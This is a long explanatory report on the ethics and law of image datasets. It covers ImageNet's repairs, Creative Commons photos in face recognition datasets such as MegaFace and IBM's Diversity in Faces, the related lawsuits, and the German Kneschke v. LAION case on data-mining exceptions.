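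Their 2007 paper had reported that people recognise scenes about as well at 32 by 32 pixels as in full-sized photographs. The two statements are compatible, since recognising a beach is much easier than telling whether the woman on it knew about the camera. But the pictures were as hard to check in 2006, when the makers created the dataset, as when they withdrew it.

The creators of Tiny Images cited offensive labels and pictures when they withdrew it, and that reason affected what stayed in use. CIFAR-10, a small benchmark that other researchers had built from a subset of Tiny Images with new labels, was still used after the withdrawal. New labels address a complaint about slurs, but not the use of photographs without permission from the photographers or the people in them.

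### Removing the person categories

ImageNet's makers had begun their own repairs earlier. By their account, the work started a year before they announced that they would remove many of the dataset's labels for people, and Yang and colleagues had closed downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. The announcement came as the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford were drawing attention in September 2019 with ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied those labels to visitors' own portraits. The pair declared that their project had "achieved its aims" (The Art Newspaper, 2019), and Paullada and colleagues also describe the removal as a response to the pair's work. The publicity probably did not start the repairs, though it may have hastened them.

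Twelve graduate students reviewed ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people and judged 438 offensive in any context and 1,155 sensitive, meaning offensive in some contexts, such as labels for religion or sexual orientation. Crowd workers then rated how easily each remaining label called up a mental picture, because some labels, such as "philanthropist", describe things a photograph can't show. Only 158 categories passed both tests. The version of ImageNet released in 2021 has about a million fewer pictures than the earlier one.

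The students and crowd workers judged the words used as labels. Yang and colleagues left the privacy of the people pictured outside the scope of their paper, and a picture could stay in the dataset if its label was inoffensive and visual. Luccioni and Crawford found candid photographs of people asleep on trains and in bed under the surviving label "sleeper". They also found 25,593 pictures that had lost one label but stayed in the dataset under another, including some from "cover girl" that remained under "G-string". Crawford had campaigned for the corrections she was assessing, but anyone with access to both versions of the dataset can check the count.

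Few model builders adopted the repaired version. Of the 65 models in Luccioni and Crawford's survey, 20 dated from after its release, and only one of those used it. The 2011 version, which is no longer on ImageNet's website but is still available on other sites, was used by 24 of the 65. The survey covers a single library, so adoption may be higher elsewhere. The repair also left the Challenge set's categories unchanged, as ImageNet (2021) stated when announcing it.

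### Blurring half a million faces

Only three of the Challenge set's 1,000 categories are about people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But people also appear in photographs from other categories, such as those for chairs, dogs and beer. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) set out to count them and to measure how much hiding their faces would reduce the accuracy of object recognition.

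"A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet" used Amazon's commercial face detector on every picture, and crowd workers then corrected the results. It found 562,626 faces in 243,198 of 1,431,093 pictures, or 17%. The share of pictures with faces ranged from 97.5% for bridegrooms to 0.1% for a species of tropical fish.

The team then made two altered copies of the dataset, one with the faces blurred and one with a grey box over each face. It trained 15 image-recognition networks on each of the three versions, three times each, and tested every network on the same kind of images it was trained on. The contest's official measure counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. On that measure, average accuracy on the originals was 89.1%. Blurring lowered it by an average of 0.4 percentage points and grey boxes by 0.7. When only the first guess counted, the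 average drops were 0.7 and 0.9 points, and the largest drop for any network was 1.2.

Accuracy fell by more than the average for objects that people wear or hold near the face. Five-guess accuracy fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. First-guess accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although most of those pictures contain no human face. The two breeds look so alike that networks choose between them almost arbitrarily, and the networks trained on blurred pictures happened to choose huskies more often.

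Researchers often train a network on ImageNet first and then adapt it to another task, so Yang and colleagues tested that as well. Networks first trained on blurred pictures did about as well as the others at recognising objects and scenes and at locating objects. Results were mixed on a task entirely about faces, which involved spotting features such as smiles and glasses. One older network dropped from 55.5 to 50.7 on the paper's accuracy scale, while several others improved slightly.

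Obscuring faces to protect the people photographed reduces accuracy very little in general object recognition. The other drawbacks are the labour of finding the faces and some loss of comparability with older scores. Neither is a strong reason for leaving half a million faces visible in a new dataset of everyday objects. The result does not extend to benchmarks for recognising faces or reading expressions, where the system has to examine the face.

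Blurring also offers limited protection. Yang and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee privacy, since people and machines can sometimes identify a person from clothing or height. In 20 categories chosen because the detector was likely to struggle, about one face per 50 pictures was still visible after the human check. To blur the faces, the researchers first had to show them to Amazon's software and to crowd workers. Blurring does nothing for photographers, whose pictures the researchers still copy.

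ImageNet offers the blurred version alongside the original, so the people pictured are protected only if each researcher chooses it.

### Flickr Africa and the limits of links

Some dataset creators release links to pictures instead of the files themselves. Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) did this in *Flickr Africa* and openly acknowledged the drawbacks. To see how well web photographs represent the continent, they studied 1.5 million geotagged Flickr pictures, found mostly by searching for the names of 54 African countries.

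They also recorded the licences. In searches by country name, 80.46% of the pictures were marked "All Rights Reserved", and adding the word "people" to the search raised this to 81.99%. That setting gives nobody a licence, but Flickr applies it by default, so it does not show that the photographers had considered research use and refused it. An exception may make the copying lawful even without a licence, so Naggita and colleagues go too far in concluding that most of the pictures are unavailable for training and testing "without copyright violations". Their figures do show that someone who collects such pictures would rarely have a licence to rely on, though the proportion could be different for ImageNet.

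They released web addresses to avoid duplicating protected pictures, especially ones that a user might later delete or restrict. This helps photographers, because removing a picture from Flickr also makes it unavailable to anyone who has not yet downloaded it, even if the owner doesn't know the dataset exists. But people who already have copies keep them. A benchmark made of links also shrinks over time, so two laboratories that download it a year apart may be testing on different pictures.

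Links protect the people in pictures much less than they protect the photographers. Naggita and colleagues acknowledge that the people in public Flickr pictures usually did not take them, and that nobody asked the photographers about research use either. In their sample of 2,000 pictures from Sierra Leone, 69% contained people, and foreigners had taken 169% more of the pictures than locals had, judging by users' stated home locations. The person who can withdraw a picture of a market trader in Freetown is therefore often a tourist who has gone home. The published files also list each picture's title, date, tags, latitude and longitude, which could help a stranger find the trader. Image files without this information might well reveal less.

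Naggita and colleagues still had to show 16,000 pictures to crowd workers for labelling. They justified using protected pictures by saying that they were criticising datasets whose makers ignored licences, such as the widely used benchmark COCO. They printed only pictures with permissive licences in their paper and obscured the faces. Criticism is a reasonable defence for a study about datasets, but it would not cover someone who used the same links to train a product.

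### How researchers get ImageNet now

ImageNet has moved away from links for its most popular part, the Challenge set. Its website sends people who want that set to Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, and requires a login for the full dataset. In July 2026, the newest announcement on the ImageNet home page was from March 2021.

Other organisations pass the files on or direct people to them. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, asks users in its *Dataset Card for ImageNet* to accept ImageNet's terms, and adds itself to the institutions that can end their access. The University of Washington keeps shared copies on its computing clusters under the original terms. The chip maker NVIDIA directs users of its software to ImageNet and tells them on its *Datasets* page that they are responsible for reviewing the licences. This leaves the review to individual users, who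 are the least able to trace a photographer from a file in a category folder such as "harmonica".

A dataset that distributes files can still let people withdraw. The research institute AI2 downloaded one dataset from Google Images and YouTube, and required its users to agree to "any take-down requests or instructions for deletion". ImageNet's terms have no such requirement. The universities can end a researcher's access at any time, but the terms do not require the researcher to delete the copies.

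## Creative Commons photographs in face recognition datasets

Many builders of face datasets avoided ImageNet's licensing problem by using photographs that their owners had posted on Flickr under Creative Commons licences. These licences give everyone permission in advance, so dataset builders do not have to ask for it. But the permission comes only from the copyright owner, and a face dataset mostly affects the people in the pictures.

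### What the licences require, and when

There are six standard Creative Commons licences. All of them require attribution, and most add one or two of the other conditions below.

| Condition | What it requires | When it matters for a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Credit the photographer | When someone publishes the picture or passes it on |
| Non-commercial | Avoid uses mainly aimed at commercial advantage or payment | At every copy, including private copies for training |
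| No derivatives | Share the picture only unaltered | When someone publishes an edited version; older licences do not permit private alterations either |
| Share-alike | Put the same licence on any adapted version | When someone publishes an adapted version |

These conditions bind only people who need copyright permission, because the licences' terms do not restrict fair use or other exceptions. If training a model on a picture is fair use, a company can ignore the non-commercial condition, just as it could ignore an "All Rights Reserved" notice. If no exception applies, a user who breaks a condition loses the licence and infringes copyright.

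The duty to credit photographers also depends on the stage at which their photographs are used. A team that publishes a dataset as files has to credit them, but a company that downloads the files and trains a model in private does not.

The artist Adam Harvey, who tracks face datasets, collected Flickr's own licence counts from February 2022 in *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem* (2022). About 464 million photos and videos carried one of the six Creative Commons licences. The licences barred commercial use of 302 million of these (65%) and derivatives of 136 million (29%). Credit was the only condition for 91 million (20%).

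Harvey also estimates that Creative Commons pictures make up at most 2.3% of everything on Flickr, and infers that most users don't want to share their work this way. That inference is weak, because reserving all rights is Flickr's default. The non-commercial figure is better evidence of what photographers wanted, since they had to choose that condition.

### A hundred million links

In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released YFCC100M, a list of 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos under Creative Commons licences. Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015), in *YFCC100M*, explain that they included as many videos and geotagged photos as they could and chose the rest at random. The dataset was a 12.5-gigabyte file of links and descriptions, giving each item's user, title, date, camera and licence. More than 48 million photos had map coordinates. Using software, the team found people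 in 11.3 million photos.

Thomee and colleagues reasonably complained that researchers had often gathered pictures for earlier datasets under a loose notion of academic fair use, which would generally not cover commercial research. A collection with clearly marked licences would let universities and companies work from the same data, and they called theirs "free and legal to use".

Their own figures show the limits of that phrase. Only 31.8% of the items carried licences that allow commercial use, so a company relying on the licences alone would have had to discard the rest. The paper reported this figure and mentioned rules for complying with the licences, but a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery then advertised the dataset as "free and legal for all". Harvey argues that such wording misled later dataset builders. This is hard to show, but the makers of FairFace, a face dataset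 drawn mostly from YFCC100M, wrote that its pictures could be "freely shared for a research purpose".

David Shamma, who helped create YFCC100M, told The New York Times in 2019 that the links were meant as a safeguard for owners who later deleted a picture or made it private. But IGPA's *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, a University of Illinois reprint of the Times article, reports that a security flaw sometimes let people open photos that had since been made private, and that some researchers downloaded the pictures and redistributed them. Shamma's account is also hard to reconcile with the 2015 paper, which announced that the team was uploading the photos themselves to the cloud so that the dataset would stay "accessible and intact for years to come".

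### COCO and the missing credits

COCO, which Microsoft helped fund, is a widely used benchmark for finding objects in photographs. It was published in 2014 and contains about 328,000 pictures from Flickr. People are among the objects that systems learn to find from it, though it isn't a face recognition dataset.

Harvey found that 57,245 of the 59,144 COCO pictures labelled as containing a person had a Creative Commons licence, and more than 99% of those licences required attribution. COCO credited none of the photographers, and the organisation that runs it confirmed to Harvey in 2021 that it had not attached their names. For each picture, the data file gives the licence type and a link to the image file, but the link doesn't show the photographer's name or Flickr page. A programmer can use the picture's number to look up the photographer through Flickr, but only while the picture is still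 there.

It is less clear how much credit would have been enough. Creative Commons advises that attribution in a dataset should be reasonable under the circumstances, and that a link to a page with the details may be enough. Harvey objects that even datasets with full credits make them hard to find. FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces that NVIDIA collected from Flickr, lists its photographers in a 256-megabyte file that crashed Harvey's text editor. Anyone able to train a model on FFHQ can open that file, so the objection applies more to photographers looking for their own names than to researchers. COCO's omission of photographers' names is harder to excuse, because adding a column for them would have taken very little work.

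### MegaFace and Diversity in Faces

In 2015 researchers at the University of Washington used YFCC100M to build MegaFace, a benchmark and training set for face recognition. By Harvey's count it contained 4.75 million faces of 672,057 people, cropped from 3.3 million photographs that 48,383 Flickr users had posted. The researchers particularly valued the many pictures of children, because face recognition works poorly on children.

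MegaFace distributed image files, so the licence conditions mattered more than they had for a list of links. According to Harvey, all the photographs required credit and 69% barred commercial use. The university asked users to agree to use the dataset only for non-commercial research and education. But Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and many other companies requested downloads, according to records that the Times obtained. One request came from Smartcheckr, which became the face search company Clearview AI.

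A company that requested MegaFace did not necessarily use it commercially. SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company, told the Times that it had used the dataset only for academic purposes, and the Russian company NtechLab said that it had never trained its main product on the pictures. But a good score on a famous benchmark is useful advertising, and it is doubtful that a company's tests of technology it sells count as "non-commercial".

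IBM's Diversity in Faces, released in January 2019, used about a million pictures from YFCC100M. IBM downloaded only pictures with a Creative Commons licence. It then measured each face and recorded skin colour and estimated age and gender. The ten most common tags on the pictures included "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends".

IBM wanted to help researchers make face recognition fairer, since existing datasets contained too many light-skinned men. *Copyright Law Should Not Restrict AI Systems From Using Public Data* (Center for Data Innovation, 2019) defends the project on that ground and adds that IBM was open about its source. Both points are fair, but a system that recognises dark-skinned women more accurately can also track them more accurately, so a woman might reasonably decline to contribute her face. IBM was also open with researchers without informing the people in the photographs.

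### The bind over names

Harvey argues that crediting photographers creates a dilemma for anyone who builds a face dataset from these pictures. The licence requires the photographer's name, but including it attaches a name to biometric data, which European data protection law and the Illinois biometric statute restrict. FFHQ's data file, for example, lists the photographer's name, sometimes a real one, next to the positions of 68 points on each face.

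Attribution under a Creative Commons licence names the photographer, but it can also identify the subject. In a self-portrait they are the same person, and in a family album the photographer's name is a strong clue. MegaFace left out names but kept a number linking each picture to the photographer's Flickr account. A university spokesman told the Times that the researchers had done this to honour the licences. Reporters then used the numbers to trace photographers and, through them, some of the children in the dataset. Harvey doesn't count the numbers as attribution, so by that standard MegaFace failed to credit the photographers even though it made subjects traceable.

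Legally, the dilemma is weaker than Harvey suggests, and Harvey concedes that it is untested. Removing the photographer's name does not by itself make it lawful to measure somebody's face. If the subjects have properly agreed to the use, the builder can credit the photographer without breaking either set of rules, so the dilemma mainly affects builders who never asked the subjects.

### What people said in 2019

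Most of the people affected found out from journalists. In March 2019 NBC News reported on IBM's dataset and published a tool that let Flickr users search for their own pictures. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, found a photograph of a friend's family eating ice cream, a self-portrait and about a dozen others, all of which she had put under a Creative Commons licence. She told CNN that she would have felt differently if anybody had asked her first, in an article that CBS News ran as *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*. She was worried less about her own picture than about "mission creep", according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019).

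MegaFace included photographs by Nick Alt, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, including some of children at a public event. He told the Times that he had joined Flickr because it let him choose a non-commercial licence, and that he would never have agreed to the use of his pictures for machine learning. Alt's complaint is partly about copyright, because companies may have ignored the condition he set. West, by contrast, would have felt that someone should have asked her even if IBM had followed her licence exactly.

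The people in the photographs had not chosen the licences. Chloe Papa, whose mother had put childhood pictures of her on Flickr in 2005, was 19 when the Times called. "Generally you ask people to participate in research," she said. Photographs of a 15-year-old in Las Vegas were in MegaFace because his uncle had posted pictures from a family reunion. The boy belonged to a programme that steers young people towards cybersecurity careers and was careful about what he put online, but he had been a toddler when the pictures were taken.

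Others did not mind. Chris Scheufele, a web developer in Illinois, thought that people who upload pictures should expect others to collect them. When the Times asked about the people in his photographs, he said he hadn't talked to his wife about it.

Reporters chose to quote these few people, and nobody has a good measure of opinion among Flickr users. Creative Commons asked its Twitter followers in 2021 whether openly licensed content should be used to train AI. About 48% said it depended, 32% approved and 9% disapproved. Harvey then asked whether there should be a moratorium on using openly licensed photos in face recognition datasets without informed consent, and 84% agreed. Harvey admits that both polls are unscientific, but they suggest that the answer depends heavily on the use, and a standard licence can only distinguish between commercial and non-commercial uses.

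### "They had already opted in"

Don MacAskill, the chief executive of SmugMug, which had bought Flickr in 2018, defended IBM's use of the pictures. According to Make Tech Easier, he said that photographers did not need to agree to the dataset separately because they "had already opted into the Creative Commons license". The photographers had chosen the licence deliberately, and an open licence is valuable because it lets strangers use the work without asking.

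MacAskill was right about copyright, at least where users kept to the licence conditions. A photographer who invites anyone to reuse a picture cannot fairly complain just because a stranger does so. But these licences date from 2002, and a person who chose one in 2005 so that bloggers could use a beach photograph had no reason to think of face recognition. Shamma himself told CNN that people expect reuse in general, but don't expect the specific use when they are shown it.

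The defence that the photographs were openly licensed fails altogether for the people in them, who had not opted into anything. Critics sometimes use the term "Creative Commons fallacy" for the mistake of treating an open copyright licence as if it settled every other objection to using a picture.

Creative Commons made much the same point in *Use and Fair Use*, a statement published the day after the NBC report. It says that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy" or to regulate surveillance, and that public policy should deal with those problems. Its claim that fair use allows all types of content to be used freely goes too far, because fair use depends on the facts of each case. But the organisation had good reason not to add a ban on face recognition to its licences. A ban would not bind anyone who could rely on a copyright exception, and the photographer would still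 decide for the subject.

The difference between the photographer's permission and the subject's had come up in court a decade earlier, in Chang v. Virgin Mobile. In 2007 a church youth counsellor in Texas photographed a teenager, Alison Chang, and put the picture on Flickr under a licence that required only attribution. Virgin Mobile's Australian company used it in an advertising campaign with the slogan "Dump your pen friend". The licence allowed commercial use, but Chang had not agreed to be in an advertisement, let alone a mocking one. Her family sued. In 2009 a federal court in Texas dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction over the Australian company, without ruling on her claim.

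The case therefore sets no precedent on what a photographer's licence does for the subject, but it is a good illustration because the photographer could license only his copyright. Advertisers have long dealt with this by asking the person pictured to sign an agreement called a model release. The builders of MegaFace and Diversity in Faces had nothing equivalent. *Flickr.com updates to CC4.0* (Oates, 2025) reports that Flickr adopted version 4.0 of the licences in June 2025. This version states explicitly that it does not license privacy or publicity rights. It waives them only as far as necessary, and only for the person granting the licence. The waiver could matter for a self-portrait, but it does not affect anyone else's rights.

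### The Illinois lawsuits

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets residents sue private companies that collect scans of their faces without consent, regardless of who owns the photograph. Damages are $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. The Times estimated that MegaFace contained between 6,000 and 13,000 people from Illinois, and lawyers told the newspaper that the combined liability of the companies using the dataset could exceed a billion dollars. The University of Washington replied that it was a public university and that the law applies to private entities.

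The main lawsuits concerned IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset. In 2020 two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM and then companies that had obtained the dataset, including Microsoft and Amazon. Both had uploaded photographs to Flickr, but their claims were about the use of their faces rather than copyright.

Microsoft and Amazon won in October 2022, when a federal judge in Seattle held that the Illinois law did not apply because what they did with the dataset did not take place mainly in Illinois. The rulings did not treat a Creative Commons licence as consent to a face scan. A federal judge in Illinois had let the case against IBM go ahead in September 2020, and Harvey described it as still active in May 2022.

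The Seattle rulings leave a large gap for datasets. A picture from Chicago can sit on a server in one state while an engineer in another downloads it, and the person pictured will rarely know where the server or the engineer is. In 2024, Illinois also amended the law so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as a single violation, which reduces the possible damages and makes a billion-dollar judgment much less likely.

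### Withdrawn datasets stay in use

IBM withdrew Diversity in Faces in 2019. The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace within days of the Times article that October. By then hundreds of research groups had copies, and other teams had built new datasets from it. One of these, DiveFace, sorted about 140,000 MegaFace pictures by gender and three broad ethnic groups.

Getting a single picture removed was also difficult. *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (Price, 2019) reported that IBM offered to delete pictures on request, but photographers had to email links to them and IBM had not published a list of the users whose pictures it had included. The NBC reporter Olivia Solon called removal "almost impossible", according to Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*.

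NVIDIA put a tool online for finding pictures in FFHQ and suggested that people who objected make their photo private, change its licence or add the tag "no_cv", for "no computer vision". But a photographer can't revoke a Creative Commons licence for people who already have the picture, so a new licence on Flickr does not bind them. NVIDIA also distributes the files itself, and removes a picture only if the photographer also emails the company. *FFHQ Dataset* (Harvey, 2023) reports that 7,734 of the 67,646 source photographs had been deleted from Flickr or made private by August 2023, up from 3,262 in 2019, and that all were still in the dataset. Some of those users may simply have closed their accounts, so the removals may not all have been objections.

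*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, provides the best evidence on what happens after a whole dataset is withdrawn. It examines nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces and people, or work derived from those datasets. Two of the three, Duke MTMC (the campus footage) and MS-Celeb-1M (Microsoft's large collection of faces from the web), had been withdrawn in 2019. Neither relied on Creative Commons pictures, but copies of any popular dataset spread in the same way.

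In a sample of about a fifth of the papers, those published in 2020 used Duke MTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times, so the true totals were probably several times higher. The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available on two websites. The original Duke footage was no longer available, but two derived datasets still contained images from it. An earlier post by the same team, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, had reported at least 135 papers that used the Duke data after its withdrawal, many of them at leading conferences.

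Some researchers who used MS-Celeb-1M or Duke MTMC may not have known that anything was wrong with the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A creator of Duke MTMC apologised, but not through the dataset's official channels. Peng and colleagues conclude that neither team clearly told people to stop using the data.

Dataset licences also did not stop developers from releasing trained models for commercial use. MS-Celeb-1M's terms allowed only non-commercial research, yet 18 of the 21 code repositories that offered models trained on it used licences permitting commercial use. On a discussion site, one developer wrote that everyone assumes dataset licences do not cover trained models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues treat such remarks as anecdotal, but the licences used by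 the repositories are stronger evidence.

They recommend that dataset creators state whether the terms cover trained models, and that conferences require authors to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn. The second measure looks more promising, because a researcher who cannot publish results has little reason to keep using the data. It would not affect a company or police force that does not plan to publish.

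### Creative Commons after 2019

Sources disagree about whether the face datasets broke the licences. Tarkowski and Warso (2023), in *AI_Commons*, a report for the think tank Open Future, write that the MegaFace case seemed not to breach the licence conditions. They also report Harvey's evidence of missing credits and commercial use, and the view of some experts that such breaches are irrelevant if a copyright exception covers the copying. Harvey's reading of the conditions is better supported, but whether anyone had to follow them depends on whether an exception applies, which no court has decided for MegaFace.

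Tarkowski and Warso think open licences should be only a minimum, and that datasets should also follow rules on privacy and research ethics. When someone at one of their workshops asked who was at fault, the answer was that everyone was.

In its 2025 guidance on AI training, Creative Commons repeats its position that the licences apply only where copyright does, so a developer who can rely on an exception need not follow their conditions. Where permission is needed, it holds that a non-commercial restriction applies at every stage, from copying the pictures to sharing the trained model. On that reading, a company could not avoid the restriction by having a university train the model first.

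In June 2025 Creative Commons proposed CC signals, machine-readable statements that the holder of a collection can attach to it to set out what they want in return when AI developers use the material. The proposal had four versions, in which the holder asks for credit, for money or other support, for a contribution to the wider community, or for the resulting AI system to be open. Creative Commons expected the signals to work partly through law and partly as a social norm, so a developer could often ignore them without legal risk. In December 2025 it also gave cautious support to "pay-to-crawl" systems, in which websites charge AI companies for automated access.

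CC signals would let West and Alt say more about reuse than a 2005 licence did, if Flickr offered the signals and developers paid attention to them. The signals would do little for Papa or the teenager in Las Vegas, because the collection's holder sets the signal and the people in the photographs have no say in it.

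## Kneschke v. LAION and Europe's data-mining exceptions

Unlike a CC signal, a copyright owner's refusal to allow data mining can bind developers under European law, but only if it is made in the right form. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, has tested that condition by suing LAION, a German association that downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 while building the link dataset LAION-5B.

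### How LAION built its dataset

LAION is a non-profit whose stated purpose is to support research and education. Its LAION-5B dataset has 5.85 billion entries and is free for anyone to download. *KI und Urheberrecht*, a press release from the Hamburg appeal court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht), describes the dataset as a kind of table of links and picture descriptions.

CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) translates a press release in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, describes how LAION built its dataset. LAION began with an existing American dataset that listed the web addresses and descriptions of pictures. It extracted the addresses and downloaded every picture from the site that hosted it. Software then compared each picture with its description, and LAION dropped the pairs that did not match well enough.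 It copied the addresses and descriptions of the remaining pairs into its own dataset. That dataset does not include the picture files, which its builders say they discarded.

LAION made the comparison because the text attached to a web picture is often just a file name or a slogan, and a model that learns to generate pictures from descriptions needs descriptions that match the pictures. LAION needed the pictures themselves to make this comparison, so it had to download at least 5.85 billion of them, even though the finished dataset contains no pictures.

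### One picture from a stock agency

Kneschke had licensed his photograph to a stock agency, which showed a preview on its website. LAION downloaded the preview in the second half of 2021. Under the site's terms since at least January of that year, visitors could not "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access anything on the site "for any purpose". The clause, which the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reprints, lists downloading, indexing, scraping and caching as examples.

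The agency had written this refusal, and Kneschke presumably had no say in its wording or in the technical settings of the agency's website. He asked the court for an injunction to stop LAION from copying the picture. His claim rested on copyright alone, so the judges had no reason to ask who, if anyone, appears in the photograph.

### Who may mine, and who may refuse

Europe's two data-mining exceptions come from the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. An EU directive sets goals that national laws must meet, and Germany put these exceptions into two sections of its copyright act.

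| | Research exception | General exception |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Article 3 | Article 4 |
| German copyright act | Section 60d | Section 44b |
| Who may copy | Universities, research institutes and other bodies that do scientific research, on conditions such as having non-commercial purposes; also heritage institutions such as museums | Anyone, including companies |
| For what | Data mining for scientific research | Data mining for any purpose |
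| Which works | Works the user can lawfully access | Works the user can lawfully access |
| Can the copyright owner refuse? | No | Yes, but for works online only in machine-readable form |

The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to produce information, for example about trends or correlations. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* explains that lawful access covers content that is freely available online.

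A contract cannot override the research exception, because Article 7 of the directive makes contrary terms unenforceable. The general exception has no such protection. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* calls the research exception "broad and unrestricted", which is slightly too strong. Like every EU copyright exception, it must pass the "three-step test": it may apply only in certain special cases, must not impair the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unduly harm the owner's legitimate interests.

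Both exceptions allow people to make copies, but neither gives them a general right to publish those copies. A laboratory can rely on them to download photographs for analysis, but it needs a licence or some other exception to release a benchmark as image files. Under these articles, only copyright owners can opt out, not the people pictured, although LAION-5B exposed some of those people to serious harm.

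### Why the research exception applied

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. It held that making a dataset for training AI can count as scientific research, and that LAION qualified by offering the dataset to scientists free of charge. The court thought it irrelevant that companies could also use the dataset, or that LAION was not pursuing its own research questions.

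Kneschke appealed, and on 10 December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg also ruled against him. The court considered the making of the dataset applied research because it was a methodical, verifiable process aimed at future knowledge. LAION's statutes commit it to non-profit work and it gives its results away, so the court found no commercial purpose. The judges saw commercial use by others as part of the open-source approach.

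This reading is generous because it justifies the copying by research that someone else may do later, or that may never happen. EU law gives little help in judging whether it is too generous. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more* points out that EU legislation has mentioned scientific research since at least 1992 without defining it. The European Commission has now proposed a definition for the GDPR. The preamble to the EU's Data Governance Act excludes research that a company does to develop or improve its products. LAION would probably still qualify under a rule like that, but a company's laboratory might not.

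LAION's status does not protect the companies that use its list. A company that wants to train a model on LAION-5B has to download the pictures again, and those new copies need their own legal justification. If the company is not a research organisation, it has to rely on the general exception and check for opt-outs. Using the list saves it the work of finding and sorting the pictures.

### Why the plain-language refusal failed

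The Regional Court had left open whether the general exception also applied, and the appeal court held that it did. LAION's software had analysed the photograph to check whether the description matched it, and the judges considered the result to be information within the meaning of the statute. They also found that the copying passed the three-step test. LAION could therefore rely on the general exception unless the agency's ban on bots was a valid opt-out.

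The two courts disagreed about whether an opt-out in ordinary language was enough. The Regional Court had remarked, without needing to decide the point, that it generally was, because software could interpret it. The appeal court agreed that machines had to be able to interpret the notice, and added that detecting it was not enough. It relied on the German legislature's explanation that the rule should let processes run automatically. It found that Kneschke had not shown that software could interpret the agency's clause in the second half of 2021.

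A crawler, a program that visits web pages and downloads what it finds, could easily detect the word "bots" on the agency's terms page in 2021. It is much harder for a crawler to work out from item 18 in a list of restrictions on another page that a particular preview image is off limits. The usual alternative is robots.txt, a file at a standard address on a website that lists in a fixed vocabulary which crawlers may visit which pages. A crawler can check it before downloading anything.

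The court's reasoning fits the purpose of the rule, but it puts Kneschke in an awkward position because he had to prove what software could do several years earlier with a notice he had not written. His best counter-argument is that the directive's preamble mentions a website's terms and conditions as a machine-readable means of opting out, and Hannes Snellman lists them too. LAION's supporters can reply that the terms still have to be in a form that machines can process. LAION's software was already comparing ordinary language with pictures in 2021, but scoring a caption is much simpler than interpreting a contract.

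The ruling depends on the technology of 2021, so it does not settle whether the same clause would work now. Language models in 2026 can easily read it, but running a model on the terms of every website would still add to the cost of a very large crawl.

The research exception allows no opt-out, so Kneschke would have lost even if the agency had opted out correctly in a robots.txt file. The dispute about machine-readable form matters much more to companies, which can usually rely only on the general exception.

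### The appeal in Karlsruhe

heise online's *AI Training* reported that the Hamburg appeal court allowed Kneschke to take the case to the Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe. That court heard it on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, a news agency report on the hearing, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction, leaving only the question of whether an exception justified it. Koch stressed that the case was about making the dataset and that it did not matter whether anyone had later trained a model with it.

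Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not been data mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and LAION's software compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. The German statute's wording favours LAION, since it refers to analysing "one or more" works. Kneschke's argument would also exclude much large-scale analysis, because software that analyses a billion pictures usually processes them singly or in small batches.

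The Federal Court had not ruled by early December 2026. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date for its decision, which could be a referral to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The German rules implement an EU directive, so the judges must refer the question if the directive's meaning is unclear. Kneschke and LAION could then wait a long time for a final answer.

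### Do the exceptions cover training?

The Hamburg appeal court declined to decide whether the general exception also covers training. It considered only the comparison of picture and description, which happens before training. People who cite the case as a ruling that AI companies may train on photographs therefore overstate it.

A Munich court did address training, in the music rights society GEMA's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to an editor's summary of the judgment in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian legal database, section 44b covers copies made while assembling training data but not copies made in training the model, because training does more than prepare for data mining. The case has gone to the Munich appeal court. If this view prevails, a company could lawfully build a collection of photographs in Germany but still need a licence to train on it.

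Advocate General Szpunar took the opposite view in his opinion of 3 November 2026 on the Hungarian publisher's case, Like Company v Google. The publisher complained that Google's chatbot Gemini had used its articles, citing as an example a summary of a story about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, notes that the publisher did not claim copyright in the articles. It relied on a separate right that lets press publishers control online use of their publications.

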